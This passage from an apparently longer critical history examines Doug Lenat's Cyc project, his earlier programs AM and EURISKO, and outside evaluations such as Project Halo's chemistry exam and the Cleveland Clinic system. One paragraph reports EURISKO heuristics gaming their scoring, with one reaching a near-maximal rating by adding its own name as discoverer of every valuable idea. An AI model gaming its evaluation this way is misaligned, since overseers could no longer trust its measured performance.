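Still, the prover was the part of Cyc meant to work on anything its language, CycL, could express. Without it, Cyc could store statements that none of its remaining methods could use. CycL's expressiveness is therefore a much better guide to what people could write down for Cyc than to what Cyc could infer.

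This also weakens Lenat and Feigenbaum's hypothesis that "Knowledge Is All There Is", at least as they first stated it. Cyc's programmers wrote many of its reasoning strategies as separate programs, not as knowledge for a standard program to apply. Lenat could have replied that an algorithm for balancing equations is also knowledge, which is fair. But then the knowledge that people had to supply included many algorithms, which the early estimates of how many assertions Cyc needed did not count.

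### How general the modules made Cyc

New modules often came from Cycorp's commercial work. When Cyc could solve a client's problem but took too long, the team showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided all those steps. Programmers then turned the explanation into a module, sometimes with its own notation, as they did for chemical equations. This is still knowledge engineering, with the expert supplying a method as well as facts. A program that relies on it does not meet the condition that a generally intelligent program should handle new tasks without builders adding knowledge for each one.

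Cyc had 20 modules by 1989, about 1,000 by 2007 and over 1,100 in 2023. The slowdown after 2007 could mean that the existing modules covered most kinds of problem, which would be a good sign, or that the programmers put new special methods elsewhere.

A former Cycorp programmer's account supports the second explanation. Much of what Cyc produced for clients, this person wrote, came from algorithms staff had built by hand, either in the engine or in the knowledge base. Programmers with a deadline sometimes wrote a shortcut to produce an answer that Lenat believed Cyc was deriving from general principles. This is one anonymous account, and other staff may have seen different projects. But it fits the published description of how modules came about, and it means a successful demonstration was not necessarily evidence of general reasoning.

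Cyc's defenders can point out that people may not have a general theorem prover either. Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. Some experimental evidence supports the narrower claim that people reason better with familiar material than with abstract logic. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they had to turn over to check whether a rule had been broken. None succeeded when the rule was about letters and numbers, but about three-quarters did when a rule with the same logical form was about the legal drinking age.

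So Cyc's reliance on special methods doesn't show that its approach was wrong, and switching off the prover may have been a sensible engineering decision. Lenat and Marcus report that the modules worked well together. They say that Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long within seconds, and that on a typical laptop it could almost instantly answer any of "trillions of trillions" of common-sense questions, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had.

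That number is a poor measure of how deeply Cyc could reason. One rule about thumbs gives a separate conclusion for everyone who ever lived, and the question about Lincoln's family needs only a few easy steps. The hundred-step arguments are more impressive, but Lenat and Marcus give no figures for how often Cyc found one when it should have. They also concede that Cyc was often not fast enough, and certainly not as fast as the chatbots of 2023.

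They do give one example of when long chains became practical. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, Cyc looked for biological explanations of statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. One chain went from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. Cyc was exponentially faster at explaining a known link than at proposing chains with no target. Any search program that knows both ends of a chain can search faster by working from each end and meeting in the middle. With ten choices per step, two ten-step searches contain 20 billion paths, while a single 20-step search contains five billion times as many. But a person or another program first has to supply the link to explain.

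The defence based on human reasoning also leaves out how people acquire their special methods. Someone who balances chemical equations every day finds shortcuts through practice, without a programmer supplying them. Cycorp's two learning experiments improved the order in which Cyc tried its existing methods, but neither gave it a new one.

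## Why Cyc never began to learn for itself

Lenat spent most of the decade before Cyc on two programs, AM and EURISKO, that he hoped would find new ideas without a programmer's help. Both did well at first and then stalled. His explanation of why they stalled became his argument for building Cyc by hand.

### AM and its 250 rules of thumb

AM (Automated Mathematician) was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford. It started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. It had no theorem to prove and no particular goal (Lenat, 1976). It kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and carried out the task with the best reasons. A typical task was to find examples of a concept or to make a concept more general, and the results suggested further tasks.

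AM got from sets to prime numbers roughly as follows:

1. It looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One heuristic recommends loosening any condition that almost nothing meets, so AM loosened "equal" to "the same length".
2. It then replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. A row of five Ts could now serve as the number five.
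3. Operations on lists became operations on numbers, including addition and multiplication. Another heuristic recommends studying the inverse of anything interesting, and the inverse of multiplication led to divisors.
4. A further heuristic recommends looking at extreme cases. Numbers with as few divisors as possible are the primes.

AM also conjectured that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, which is true and well known. It found no mathematics on its own that was new to humanity. But when Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there, so its heuristics were useful beyond sets.

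Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that after about 200 discoveries his program AM began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent. Lenat thought the heuristics no longer fitted because he had written them for sets and AM was now working on numbers. Adding new ones raised the share only slightly.

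Lenat and John Seely Brown later calculated the limit. Each discovery had used about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to about 24 discoveries, so there were about as many discoveries as heuristics. A program with a few hundred heuristics would make a few hundred discoveries and stop, unless it could also produce new heuristics.

### Rival explanations for the stall

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gave another reason for AM's decline. AM stored each definition as Lisp code and made new concepts by altering that code. Its definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set too. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a list of lists, which is a sensible concept. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small changes to short definitions often produced something meaningful. But AM's later definitions were half a page long, and blind changes to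 code of that length usually produce nonsense. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, it looked "much more like a fluke" that AM had worked at all.

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, partly rebuilt both of Lenat's programs and found another problem. The step that turned lists into rows of Ts could recognise only a few kinds of pattern, which Lenat had fixed in advance, and a row of identical Ts contained none of them. AM could therefore use its most important step only once. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase argued that a discovery program keeps going only if it can use its new concepts as material for the next round.

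Outsiders had trouble testing any of these explanations because Lenat had not published the code. In 1984 Ritchie and Hanna criticised the thesis for leaving out too much. One heuristic rated a conjecture as interesting if it was "frequently used", but Lenat did not specify how often that was. Ritchie and Hanna also suspected that AM's way of choosing tasks was more complicated than Lenat described, in which case the heuristics might account for less of AM's results.

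Lenat and Brown replied that some of these complaints came from misreading the thesis, and that the missing code was mostly trivial. They conceded that Lenat should have provided the code and that the thesis contained some real inconsistencies, which they blamed on the program changing daily while he was writing. More damagingly, they admitted they had noticed only while writing the reply that simple-looking pieces of code, such as the tests for "similar to" and "not often", contained a lot of knowledge about elementary mathematics. Ritchie and Hanna were therefore right on the main point, since nobody could tell from the thesis how much of AM's success came from the 250 heuristics.

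Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed. This is a little harsh on Lenat, since Haase thought Lenat's efforts to explain AM's problems were unusual in a field where most projects were dropped after a few good examples. But Lenat never published the obvious experiment of letting other people remove parts of AM to see what stopped working.

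### EURISKO and the trillion-credit fleet

Lenat addressed this by treating heuristics as concepts too. In EURISKO, a heuristic could change another heuristic and record how well the new version did. AM's heuristics had consisted of an "if" part and a "then" part, some over a page long, and changing such long pieces of code almost always produced something useless. He therefore split each heuristic in EURISKO into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

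In one case, EURISKO took a successful heuristic that checked several conditions joined by "and", and changed the "and" to "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

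EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship has about 50 features to choose, so no program could try every design. Lenat described the rules to EURISKO in 146 concepts, and it simulated some 10,000 battles between its own designs. It found that the best choice was nearly always close to an extreme. Most entrants in the 1981 national championship brought about 20 fast ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire it lost 15 ships and sank 5, which was a smaller share of its own fleet than of its opponent's. Most opponents gave up within minutes.

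The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the new ones only about a week before the event. EURISKO's general heuristics still applied, and it won again with a very different fleet. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

Lenat estimated that the credit for the win should be split "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", and added that neither could have won alone. Every morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. A fairer test of the program would have been to run it for the same 1,300 hours without his help and enter whatever fleet it produced. His human opponent in the 1981 final had also found much of the same answer, bringing heavily armoured ships with few large weapons.

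EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100 and did no harm. Lenat thought that EURISKO benefited from having no common sense, since human players copied what works in real navies. Its success is therefore poor evidence that a program needs common sense to make discoveries. It better supports the idea that a program can learn a lot when it can test each idea quickly and reliably, in this case in a simulated battle lasting 2 to 30 minutes.

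EURISKO's heuristics sometimes exploited loopholes in its scoring too. Lenat found that one new heuristic had reached almost the maximum rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable idea. Since the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, he had to make some of it inaccessible to them.

### From running out to building by hand

EURISKO was less successful in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, 11 of which were valuable new heuristics. But Lenat reported that none of its new heuristics was both powerful and specific to sets or numbers. The 1983 paper presents EURISKO as a success. Lenat concluded only later that it too had run out of discoveries, so the evidence for that is mostly his own word.

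Lenat thought the problem had only moved up a level. EURISKO's heuristics for finding heuristics were also few, and each was exhausted after a dozen or so uses. He estimated that 100 heuristics might yield 1,000 discoveries, while 100 heuristics about heuristics might yield 1,000 heuristics and then 10,000 discoveries. Each extra level multiplied the total by ten, but the process still ended.

People don't seem to run out in this way, and Lenat thought this was because they can draw analogies from everything else they know. A doctor can think of surrounding an infection as an army surrounds an enemy, but a program that holds only medical facts can't make that comparison because it knows nothing about armies. The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of concepts. AM's 115 starting concepts form 6,555 pairs, while a million form about 500 billion.

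Lenat inferred from this that a program needed a large knowledge base before it could learn for itself. As he put it in 1995, "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", so a program with too little knowledge can learn hardly anything. It could not acquire a large knowledge base by learning, so people would have to write one.

The first part of this is plausible, since a student learns calculus more easily after algebra. But it does not settle how much a program must know at the start. A small knowledge base has a fringe too, and AM extended its own for 200 discoveries. Lenat's argument also required that a small base run out and a large one not, and his two programs had shown only that a small one does. The 500 billion pairs are a difficulty as well as an advantage, because nearly all of them are useless and the program has to find the rest.

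AM may have stalled for reasons other than a lack of general knowledge. Code that had grown too long to alter or concepts that the program could not build on would also have stopped it, and a million statements about weddings and weather would not have fixed either problem. A cheaper experiment than building Cyc would have been to give EURISKO several times as much general knowledge and see whether it ran longer before stalling. The closest thing to this was Lenat's attempt to rescue AM with extra heuristics, which helped only a little. The case for Cyc was therefore a reasonable guess based on two programs.

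### The dates

The knowledge pump had a series of expected starting dates:

| Prediction made in | What Lenat or his team expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The pump would start by 1995 | In 1995 people were still entering the knowledge by hand |
| 1991 | Cyc would reach break-even, at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 | It passed 10 million assertions some time between 2001 and 2017, and the pump did not start |
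| 1995 | Cyc would learn by reading and discovery within about ten years | In 2005 Cycorp was asking the public to check statements in an online game |
| 2001 | Cyc would know as much as a typical person by 2007 and everything humanity knows by 2011 | In 2016 it had about a fifth of the 100 million assertions that Lenat had set for 2007 |

In 2001 Lenat drew a curve of Cyc's learning for the journalist Clive Thompson. It rose gently from 1985 to 2000, while staff entered knowledge by hand, and then steeply as the public joined in. It flattened about ten years later, because Lenat expected that by then Cyc would have read everything there was to read and could learn more only by doing experiments.

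The expected acceleration in Cyc's learning never came. By March 2016, when the company Lucid began to sell the system, Lenat considered Cyc essentially done. Under the original plan, the first stage would end when Cyc could take over its own education, but Lucid's staff were still adding specialist knowledge from interviews and documents. Lucid's chief executive, Michael Stewart, told MIT Technology Review that this was much like teaching a human, though a new employee can go through the documents without help.

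The last stage of the plan, in which Cyc would do its own research, also made no visible progress. Cyc grew out of two earlier programs, AM and EURISKO, but it has no published discoveries comparable to AM's prime numbers or EURISKO's fleets.

### Why reading is hard

Lenat had expected reading to be hard, and illustrated the difficulty with the word "pen". It means something to write with in "The pen is in the box", but an enclosure, such as a playpen or a sheep pen, in "The box is in the pen". The two sentences have the same grammar and the same words, so neither analyzing the grammar nor counting which words tend to occur together shows which meaning is intended.

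A program can get the right answer if it has three facts: a container has to be bigger than its contents, most boxes are bigger than a writing pen, and most enclosures are bigger than a box. It first reads "pen" in the second sentence as a writing pen, derives a contradiction, and then reads it as an enclosure. Lenat said such problems go from impossible to trivial once a program has a few facts of this kind.

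Each problem may be trivial, but a text contains many of them. A sentence with ten points at which the program has to choose between two meanings has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible readings. If the inference engine needs a second to test each one, the sentence takes about 17 minutes. A good program would rule out many readings at once, as people do, but it would still need fast inference, which Cyc often lacked. More knowledge alone would therefore not have made Cyc a good reader.

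Some translation choices also depend on working out what happened between two events. In another of Lenat's examples, Mary fills a kettle with water and, once it whistles, fills her cup from it. Japanese uses different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to infer that the water boiled in between.

### How much English Cyc could translate

Translating CycL into English was fairly easy, and by about 2001 it mostly worked. Cyc had the English word for each concept and rules for word order, so it could turn a formal statement into a stiff but readable sentence. The knowledge pump, however, needed translation from English into CycL.

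To read text, Cyc had a dictionary of about 200,000 words and phrases and several methods, from quick and rough to slow and careful. The quickest only looked for keywords. If an article contained "embassy", "grenade" and "suicide attack", Cyc could guess what kind of event it described. Other methods used templates. One looked for "was involved in kidnapping" and treated whatever came before it as the kidnapper and whatever came after as the victim. Another interpreted "the heart of" followed by a city's name as that city's downtown. The slowest method analysed the grammar of the whole sentence and built its meaning from the parts.

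Templates work well on the phrases they cover, but a template for "the heart of Baghdad" can't interpret "the heart of the problem", so somebody has to write another one. Cycorp saved some labour by using statistical methods to extract some templates automatically, but Cyc still had a collection of special cases, much like its reasoning modules.

In 1994 the project reported that its syntax module could handle about 75 percent of the sentences in newspapers. This number measures grammatical analysis, the step before a program works out what a sentence means. Both sentences about pens would count as handled even if the program could not tell which kind of pen each one meant. If failures are independent, the module would handle every sentence in only about 6 percent of ten-sentence articles (0.75¹⁰).

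In 2006 Cycorp researchers reported on a program that searched the web for facts about named people and organisations and turned them into CycL. About half of the sentences it extracted were correct. This is a better measure because it covers meaning, but it leaves out anything in the text that the program missed or didn't look for. Facts about named people are also easier to extract than common sense, because writers state them outright.

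An accuracy of 50% is too low for a program that learns unsupervised, because errors compound when it combines facts. The program could still be useful if a person checked its facts. If each check takes a minute, each correct fact takes two minutes of somebody's time, compared with an average of about eight minutes per assertion across all of Cyc. That could have made Cyc grow faster, but its growth would still have depended on how many people Cycorp employed.

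The best result came from outside Cycorp. In 2009, researchers at the University of Waikato in New Zealand automatically added about 35,000 concepts from Wikipedia to the research version of Cyc, about a third as many as Cyc had in total in 1995. Twenty-two people judged the results, which showed that the program had put most of the concepts in the right category. This tested how well the program sorted concepts, such as recognising that an article is about a city or a singer, and Wikipedia's volunteers had already done much of that sorting by giving articles categories. Few of the additions would help a program with common-sense reasoning, such as working out why Wellington was sad about Napoleon.

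The Waikato project still supports part of Lenat's argument. The researchers fed Cyc the new assertions one at a time, and it rejected those that contradicted what it already contained. The large hand-made knowledge base made learning more reliable by providing an easy way to test each new idea, as the simulated battles had for EURISKO. But the test catches only contradictions, and most false statements don't contradict anything in Cyc. For example, if Cyc has no birth date for a singer, it has no grounds for rejecting a wrong one.

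These figures measure three different things, so they can't show whether Cyc was getting closer to learning for itself. A more useful measurement would have been the share of ordinary sentences that Cyc translated completely and correctly, repeated on similar texts at one million, ten million and twenty million assertions. Lenat predicted that this share would rise as the knowledge base grew, and a steady rise would have been the best evidence for his plan.

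### Too small, or circular?

Lenat's defenders can argue that Cyc's knowledge base was still too small. His team's estimates from around 1990 implied that Cyc would need 100 million to 500 million assertions before it could learn by reading, and it ended with 30 million. On those estimates, its failure to start reading is what one would expect.

But Lenat also expected break-even at 10 million, and Cyc went far past that without starting to learn for itself. If the threshold moves up whenever Cyc reaches it, no result can count against the explanation. If size had been the main problem, Cyc should also have shown some improvement as it grew, such as falling costs for new common-sense assertions, but the published figures show no clear sign of this.

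The other explanation is that the plan was circular, because Cyc had to understand texts to gain the knowledge it needed to understand them. In this simple form, the objection would also imply that children can't gain the knowledge they need for harder books by reading. Children begin without that knowledge and get it partly from easier books. A program that can read even a few sentences correctly can use what it learns from them to read slightly harder ones.

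Lenat's own team had found that texts leave out the knowledge a reader needs, which made it harder for Cyc to learn to read by reading. A program that reads an encyclopedia gets more of what encyclopedias state, such as dates, places and names, and much less of what they leave out, such as the fact that boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Reading would therefore have added facts to Cyc quickly but done little to improve its ability to read. On this view, people had to supply nearly all of common sense by hand before Cyc could learn by reading, and reading would then have automated only the easier part of the work.

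This explanation fits the record better than size alone. It accounts for why Cyc could collect facts about famous people and sort singers from cities but still needed staff to write its general rules. It isn't conclusive, because texts contain indirect evidence of what their writers assume. Language models have since learned to use that evidence well enough to do some of the translating for a system like Cyc. Cycorp's templates couldn't use it because they extracted only what a sentence stated.

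A hand-written knowledge base of 500 million assertions might still have been enough. At eight minutes per assertion, writing it would have taken about 33,000 person-years, nearly 17 times the labour that went into Cyc.

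## What Cyc could do when it was tested

A program that depends on people for its knowledge can still reason well with what they have entered. So Cyc might have had plenty of common sense even though it never began to learn by reading, but outsiders had few chances to test whether it did.

### Vaughan Pratt's visit

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, questioned Cyc in a short session. He brought a list of prepared questions but hardly used it, because they were obviously too hard for the system. One of them apparently asked whether San Francisco is west of New York, judging by *AI humor of the day*, a forum thread about ChatGPT's answers to the same list. The programmer Hal Finney (2001) summarised what Pratt found in a mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*:

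| Cyc had | Cyc lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is a food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Pratt later complained, in Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), that Cyc had the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. Finney's summary suggests why. Cyc had an assertion leading from lack of food to hunger and another from starvation to death, but none from hunger to starvation, so the inference engine could not conclude that people die without food.

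Anyone on the team could have filled one of these gaps quickly. A single default that foods are not drinks would have covered bread and thousands of other foods. But Lenat's plan relied on general statements like this, and after ten years an obvious one was still missing.

Pratt thought Cyc's premise was wrong and that researchers should work on programs' ability to reason instead of filling them with knowledge. Lenat attributed this view to "physics envy", a wish for one elegant equation of thought. Pratt's results don't support Pratt's view very well, since no reasoning engine can use a fact that nobody has entered. They are better evidence that Cyc's coverage was patchy.

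Pratt had only one session with an early version of Cyc. Finney estimated that Cyc had about three times as many assertions by 2001, but he doubted that this would have made a qualitative difference. A second visit could have settled that, but Finney found no sign that the company had invited Pratt or any other outsider back.

### DARPA's programmes

Cyc did much better in a Pentagon test in July 1998. DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ran from 1996 to 2000, aimed to show that researchers could quickly build knowledge bases of more than 100,000 statements and answer useful questions with them. In the test, each team received 300 pages of material to enter and then complicated strategic questions to answer. The Los Angeles Times journalist Michael Hiltzik (2001) reported that Cyc had outscored a dozen other systems combined, but this was Cycorp's own account of the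 scores.

Finney saw no conflict between this result and Pratt's. Cycorp's staff had years of practice at turning documents into assertions, and Cyc was good at combining facts once it had them. The Pentagon supplied the facts for its test, whereas Pratt asked about things everybody knows, which somebody should already have entered. The 1998 result is therefore good evidence of skilled knowledge engineering but provides little evidence about common sense.

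DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation (2000–2004), aimed to remove the need for knowledge engineers. Cycorp contributed KRAKEN, a tool that let experts with no training in logic enter what they knew. One evaluation in the programme used about ten pages of a biology textbook and a set of test questions. The questions did not come from an established exam, so nobody could compare the programs' scores with students'.

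### Project Halo's chemistry exam

Project Halo fixed that problem. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The teams came from the California research institute SRI International, the German company Ontoprise, and Cycorp. Their programs then took an exam modelled on the Advanced Placement (AP) test, which American school students can take for college credit.

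The teams had four months to enter the material, which covered calculations with chemical formulas, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium. Vulcan then locked the programs on identical servers before releasing 100 new questions. Each team spent two weeks translating the questions into its own formal language, so the programs did not have to understand English. A committee checked that the translations did not give away extra information. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately.

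| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers correct | About 70% | About 70% | Just over 50% |
| Overall rank for correct answers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Starting point | A library of general concepts | Nothing | About 14,000 concepts from Cyc |
| Chemists helping to write the knowledge | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to complete the exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Time after later improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | About 27 hours |

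All three did better than Vulcan had expected, an impressive result for four months' work. Most of the graders gave each program more than 40 percent for correct answers, which is comparable to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, where the average human score was 2.82. The programs only had to cover 70 pages, and people had translated the questions for them, but the questions themselves were new.

Cycorp's program lost some marks because of how it answered multiple-choice questions. It first tried to prove one of the five options correct. If that failed, it tried to prove the others wrong. Sometimes it could not rule out enough of them and gave more than one answer, which earned no marks. In the section of detailed, mostly numerical questions, which had no options to choose from, it scored slightly higher than both rivals.

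The results of the third section are more damaging to Lenat's theory. This section went a little beyond the syllabus, and some of its questions called for common sense, such as why tap water conducts electricity well although pure water does not. The organisers wanted to see whether the general knowledge that SRI and Cycorp already had would help. SRI clearly won the section, but Cycorp did not do as well as the organisers had expected. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either rival's, yet its team could not demonstrate any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. Some of Cycorp's own staff co-wrote the analysis that reached this conclusion.

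SRI may have led because its chemists condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary for the engineers to encode. Comparing Cycorp with Ontoprise is fairer, because neither used chemists. Ontoprise started from scratch and still finished slightly ahead overall. Part of that gap came from Cycorp's multiple-choice method. Vulcan had also chosen a self-contained subject that did not require diagrams or uncertain reasoning, so common sense was less useful than it would be in most fields. Still, if Cyc's breadth made new fields much easier to encode, Cycorp should have had some visible advantage.

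### Why the programs lost marks

All three programs failed on some of the same questions. One was to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. The first is the number of oxygen atoms in one molecule, and the second is the number of molecules. Each program had enough knowledge to work this out but no method for comparing the two uses.

Another question asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's strength by its concentration and takes the square root:

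[H⁺] = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so pH ≈ 7.4

An acid cannot have a pH above 7 under ordinary conditions. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies, and including them gives a pH just under 7. A good student would notice the absurd answer and ask which assumption failed. To do the same, a program has to reason about the method it used as well as about chemistry. This failure is a small case of brittleness, like that of the expert system that had no way to detect that a barrel of penicillin was too much.

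Cyc's explanations were usually correct, and it could generate one for every answer it got right. But the graders found them hard to read, because trivial steps obscured the main chemical idea. Some explanations were more than 16 pages long. A complete proof is useful for checking a program, but a student would want to know which two or three steps matter.

The work cost about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 per team. At that rate, encoding a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. Part of the expense came from adding knowledge the book left out. After Ontoprise had encoded the text, its program could answer only about 30 percent of the sample questions, and the team had to refine the knowledge base to reach about 70 percent. Cycorp also had to rework much of what it had taken from the book once it turned to the sample questions.

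### The Terrorism Knowledge Base

Cycorp's paying customers wanted something more practical than exam answers. From 2004 to 2008 it ran the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which covered more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. A typical assertion was that a certain group was founded in 1990. An analyst asked a question in four steps:

1. The analyst typed it in fairly formal English.
2. Cyc matched keywords, phrases and grammar, used common-sense restrictions to discard unlikely meanings, and offered several fragments of CycL.
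3. The analyst clicked on the correct fragments, and Cyc combined them into a full query.
4. The inference engine looked for answers and displayed its reasons.

One question was which terrorists could learn to make which biological agents. Cyc's answers included Masami Tsuchiya of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. A conventional database could have listed the cult's members and attacks, but somebody would have had to define "capable of learning to make" in terms of facts such as a person's training before it could answer this question. Cyc could draw on general rules for that, which is an advantage if analysts keep asking questions that the database's designers did not foresee.

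The knowledge base had more than 200,000 assertions, or about 22 for each person, group and attack. Most were probably simple records like those in an ordinary database. A lightly trained intelligence specialist could add up to 100 an hour using a form that Cyc partly filled in. Someone who typed "skating boy" was asked whether this meant a boy who was skating or a boy who skated professionally. People therefore resolved ambiguities that Cyc would have had to resolve alone if it were reading a newspaper.

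According to one press report, Cyc's work on terrorism included a suggestion that terrorists might send anthrax through the mail, made six months before somebody did. Cyc also proposed that al-Qaeda might attack the Hoover Dam with 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives. A program that generates many scenarios will probably get some right, so the anthrax story means little without a count of the others. The dolphin scenario suggests that Cyc did not reliably use common sense to reject bad ones.

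### The Cleveland Clinic

Between 2007 and 2010, Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic developed a system that let doctors search records of heart operations for groups of patients to study, without knowing how the database was organised. A doctor might type "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve". As in the terrorism system, Cyc suggested formal fragments, the doctor picked the right ones, and Cyc assembled them into a query.

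Once the query was precise, much of the remaining work was ordinary retrieval. A conventional database can easily find every patient who had a given operation in 2008 and received a given kind of valve. Cyc was most useful earlier, when it connected a doctor's words to the categories in the records. A table of medical synonyms and categories could have done part of this, but a programmer would have had to anticipate more questions. By 2012 Cyc was one component of a larger system. It interpreted the questions and did some further inference, while the records were in a database of 120 million simple three-part statements, the kind of representation Lenat had long considered too limited.

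Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 percent of Cyc's knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. This is the best figure anyone has given for the benefit of a shared knowledge base. If the work had fallen in the same proportion, each new application would have taken one-twentieth of the work of building it from scratch, well within the range Lenat hoped for.

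But the percentage measures which assertions Cyc used, and a program built another way might not have needed them. Suppose Cyc argues from the statements that a valve replacement is an operation, that an operation is an event and that every event has a date. All three count as reuse, but a database designer would get the same result by adding a column labelled "date of operation". To find out how much work Cyc's existing knowledge saved, somebody would have to build the same application with and without it and compare the costs. Project Halo came closest to this comparison and found no saving.

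### What customers and former staff reported

Cycorp kept finding customers for decades. Its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) promoted the system as an alternative to machine learning, which needs a lot of training data and, according to the company, can't explain its results. Known projects included predicting oil pump breakdowns and finding out why a chip factory produced faulty chips. This work was useful but typical of expert systems. Lenat told the 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers that Cycorp was effectively an expert-systems company, and the last large one still in business.

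Some people who said they had worked at Cycorp described it anonymously on an internet forum. Their accounts can't be verified, and they are mixed. Some were positive about the company's intellectual culture, its commercial success and the technical problems it had solved in reasoning over a large knowledge base. One wrote that on many projects it was hard to identify "exactly where the 'AI' is happening". This person suspected that a modern database could have delivered a large fraction of the results, and wasn't sure that the remaining "10% or whatever" justified a much more complicated system. This guess fits what is known about the two best-documented applications.

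Cycorp stayed in business, so its customers must have valued something it did, but that may not have been Cyc's common-sense knowledge. A client may have paid for a good team of logicians to study its business for six months and write the right rules.

### Why neither side could prove its case

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic AI, reviewed work on common-sense reasoning in 2015 and found it very difficult to tell what Cyc had achieved. Nobody had published a systematic evaluation, and several organisations that had tested Cyc kept their results private. It was also unclear how much of the knowledge base was common sense and how much was specialist material on medicine or terrorism.

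Davis (2016) wrote in *Evaluating CYC* that most AI researchers considered the project a very elaborate failure. When their own programs needed everyday knowledge, they usually used Wikipedia, ConceptNet or almost anything else instead of Cyc. Davis thought they might be making a mistake but could not show it. He wrote that Cyc's customers were presumably "reasonably well satisfied", since they had kept paying, but that outsiders could not interpret this without knowing in detail how they used it.

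An evaluation would have been hard to design even with Cycorp's full cooperation. Researchers can test a translation program on a sample of translations, but Cyc had no single task. Davis expected nearly all its hand-written assertions to be true, so checking a few hundred of them would reveal little. Its omissions matter more, but there is no list of common-sense knowledge to compare Cyc against. Copeland warned in 1997 that the project might collapse under the difficulty of the work and teach researchers little about whether its basic assumptions were right.

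Davis proposed taking sample inferences and asking whether Cyc had the necessary knowledge, whether its engine could use it, and how much work it would take to add whatever was missing. These questions distinguish failures that otherwise look alike. Cyc lacked knowledge of the link between hunger and starvation, but for the question about HNO₃ it lacked a method of reasoning. Davis roughly estimated that the evaluation would have taken four or five experts several months' work each, spread over about two years, plus substantial help from Cycorp.

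He also wanted the company to publish many more worked examples, each with variants. If Cyc infers that a father smiles when his daughter takes her first step, readers would also want to see what it infers when she takes it towards a busy road. Without variants, nobody can tell whether the program has a general understanding of the situation or just a rule that happens to fit. Most of Cycorp's published examples combined facts about categories with simple restrictions on which kinds of things can go together.

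Later evidence was similar. *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (Davis, 2020) analysed thousands of common-sense questions generated from Cyc to test other AI programs. In 673 of them, two people made a bet, for example that no sea is a picnic ham. Another 639 asked what time someone returned a missed call, but only 288 combinations of times were possible, so questions were repeated, one of them eight times. A template about car inspections had wrong answers because several of the listed faults would make a car fail. Davis concluded that the questions mostly showed a huge system of categories and "a random collection of inference techniques". Questions generated in bulk are unlikely to show a program at its best, but Cycorp had published few better ones.

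### How general the ability was

In these tests, Cyc could answer new questions in fields its staff had prepared it for, sometimes about as well as a typical student. PUFF and MYCIN had each done this in one field, but Cyc did it in chemistry, terrorism and heart surgery, using the same language and many of the same general concepts. This made it broader than any single expert system.

That is still a long way from general intelligence as defined here, because people had to add knowledge for each field. The staff worked for four months before the chemistry exam, and the clinic's questions required 120,000 new assertions. Engineers had also moved MYCIN's engine between fields by giving it new rules. Cyc was supposed to go further by greatly reducing the work each new field required, but there is no good public evidence that it did.

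Pratt's short session in 1994 is the closest thing to a published test without such preparation. In that session, Cyc could not connect going without food to dying.

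## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project

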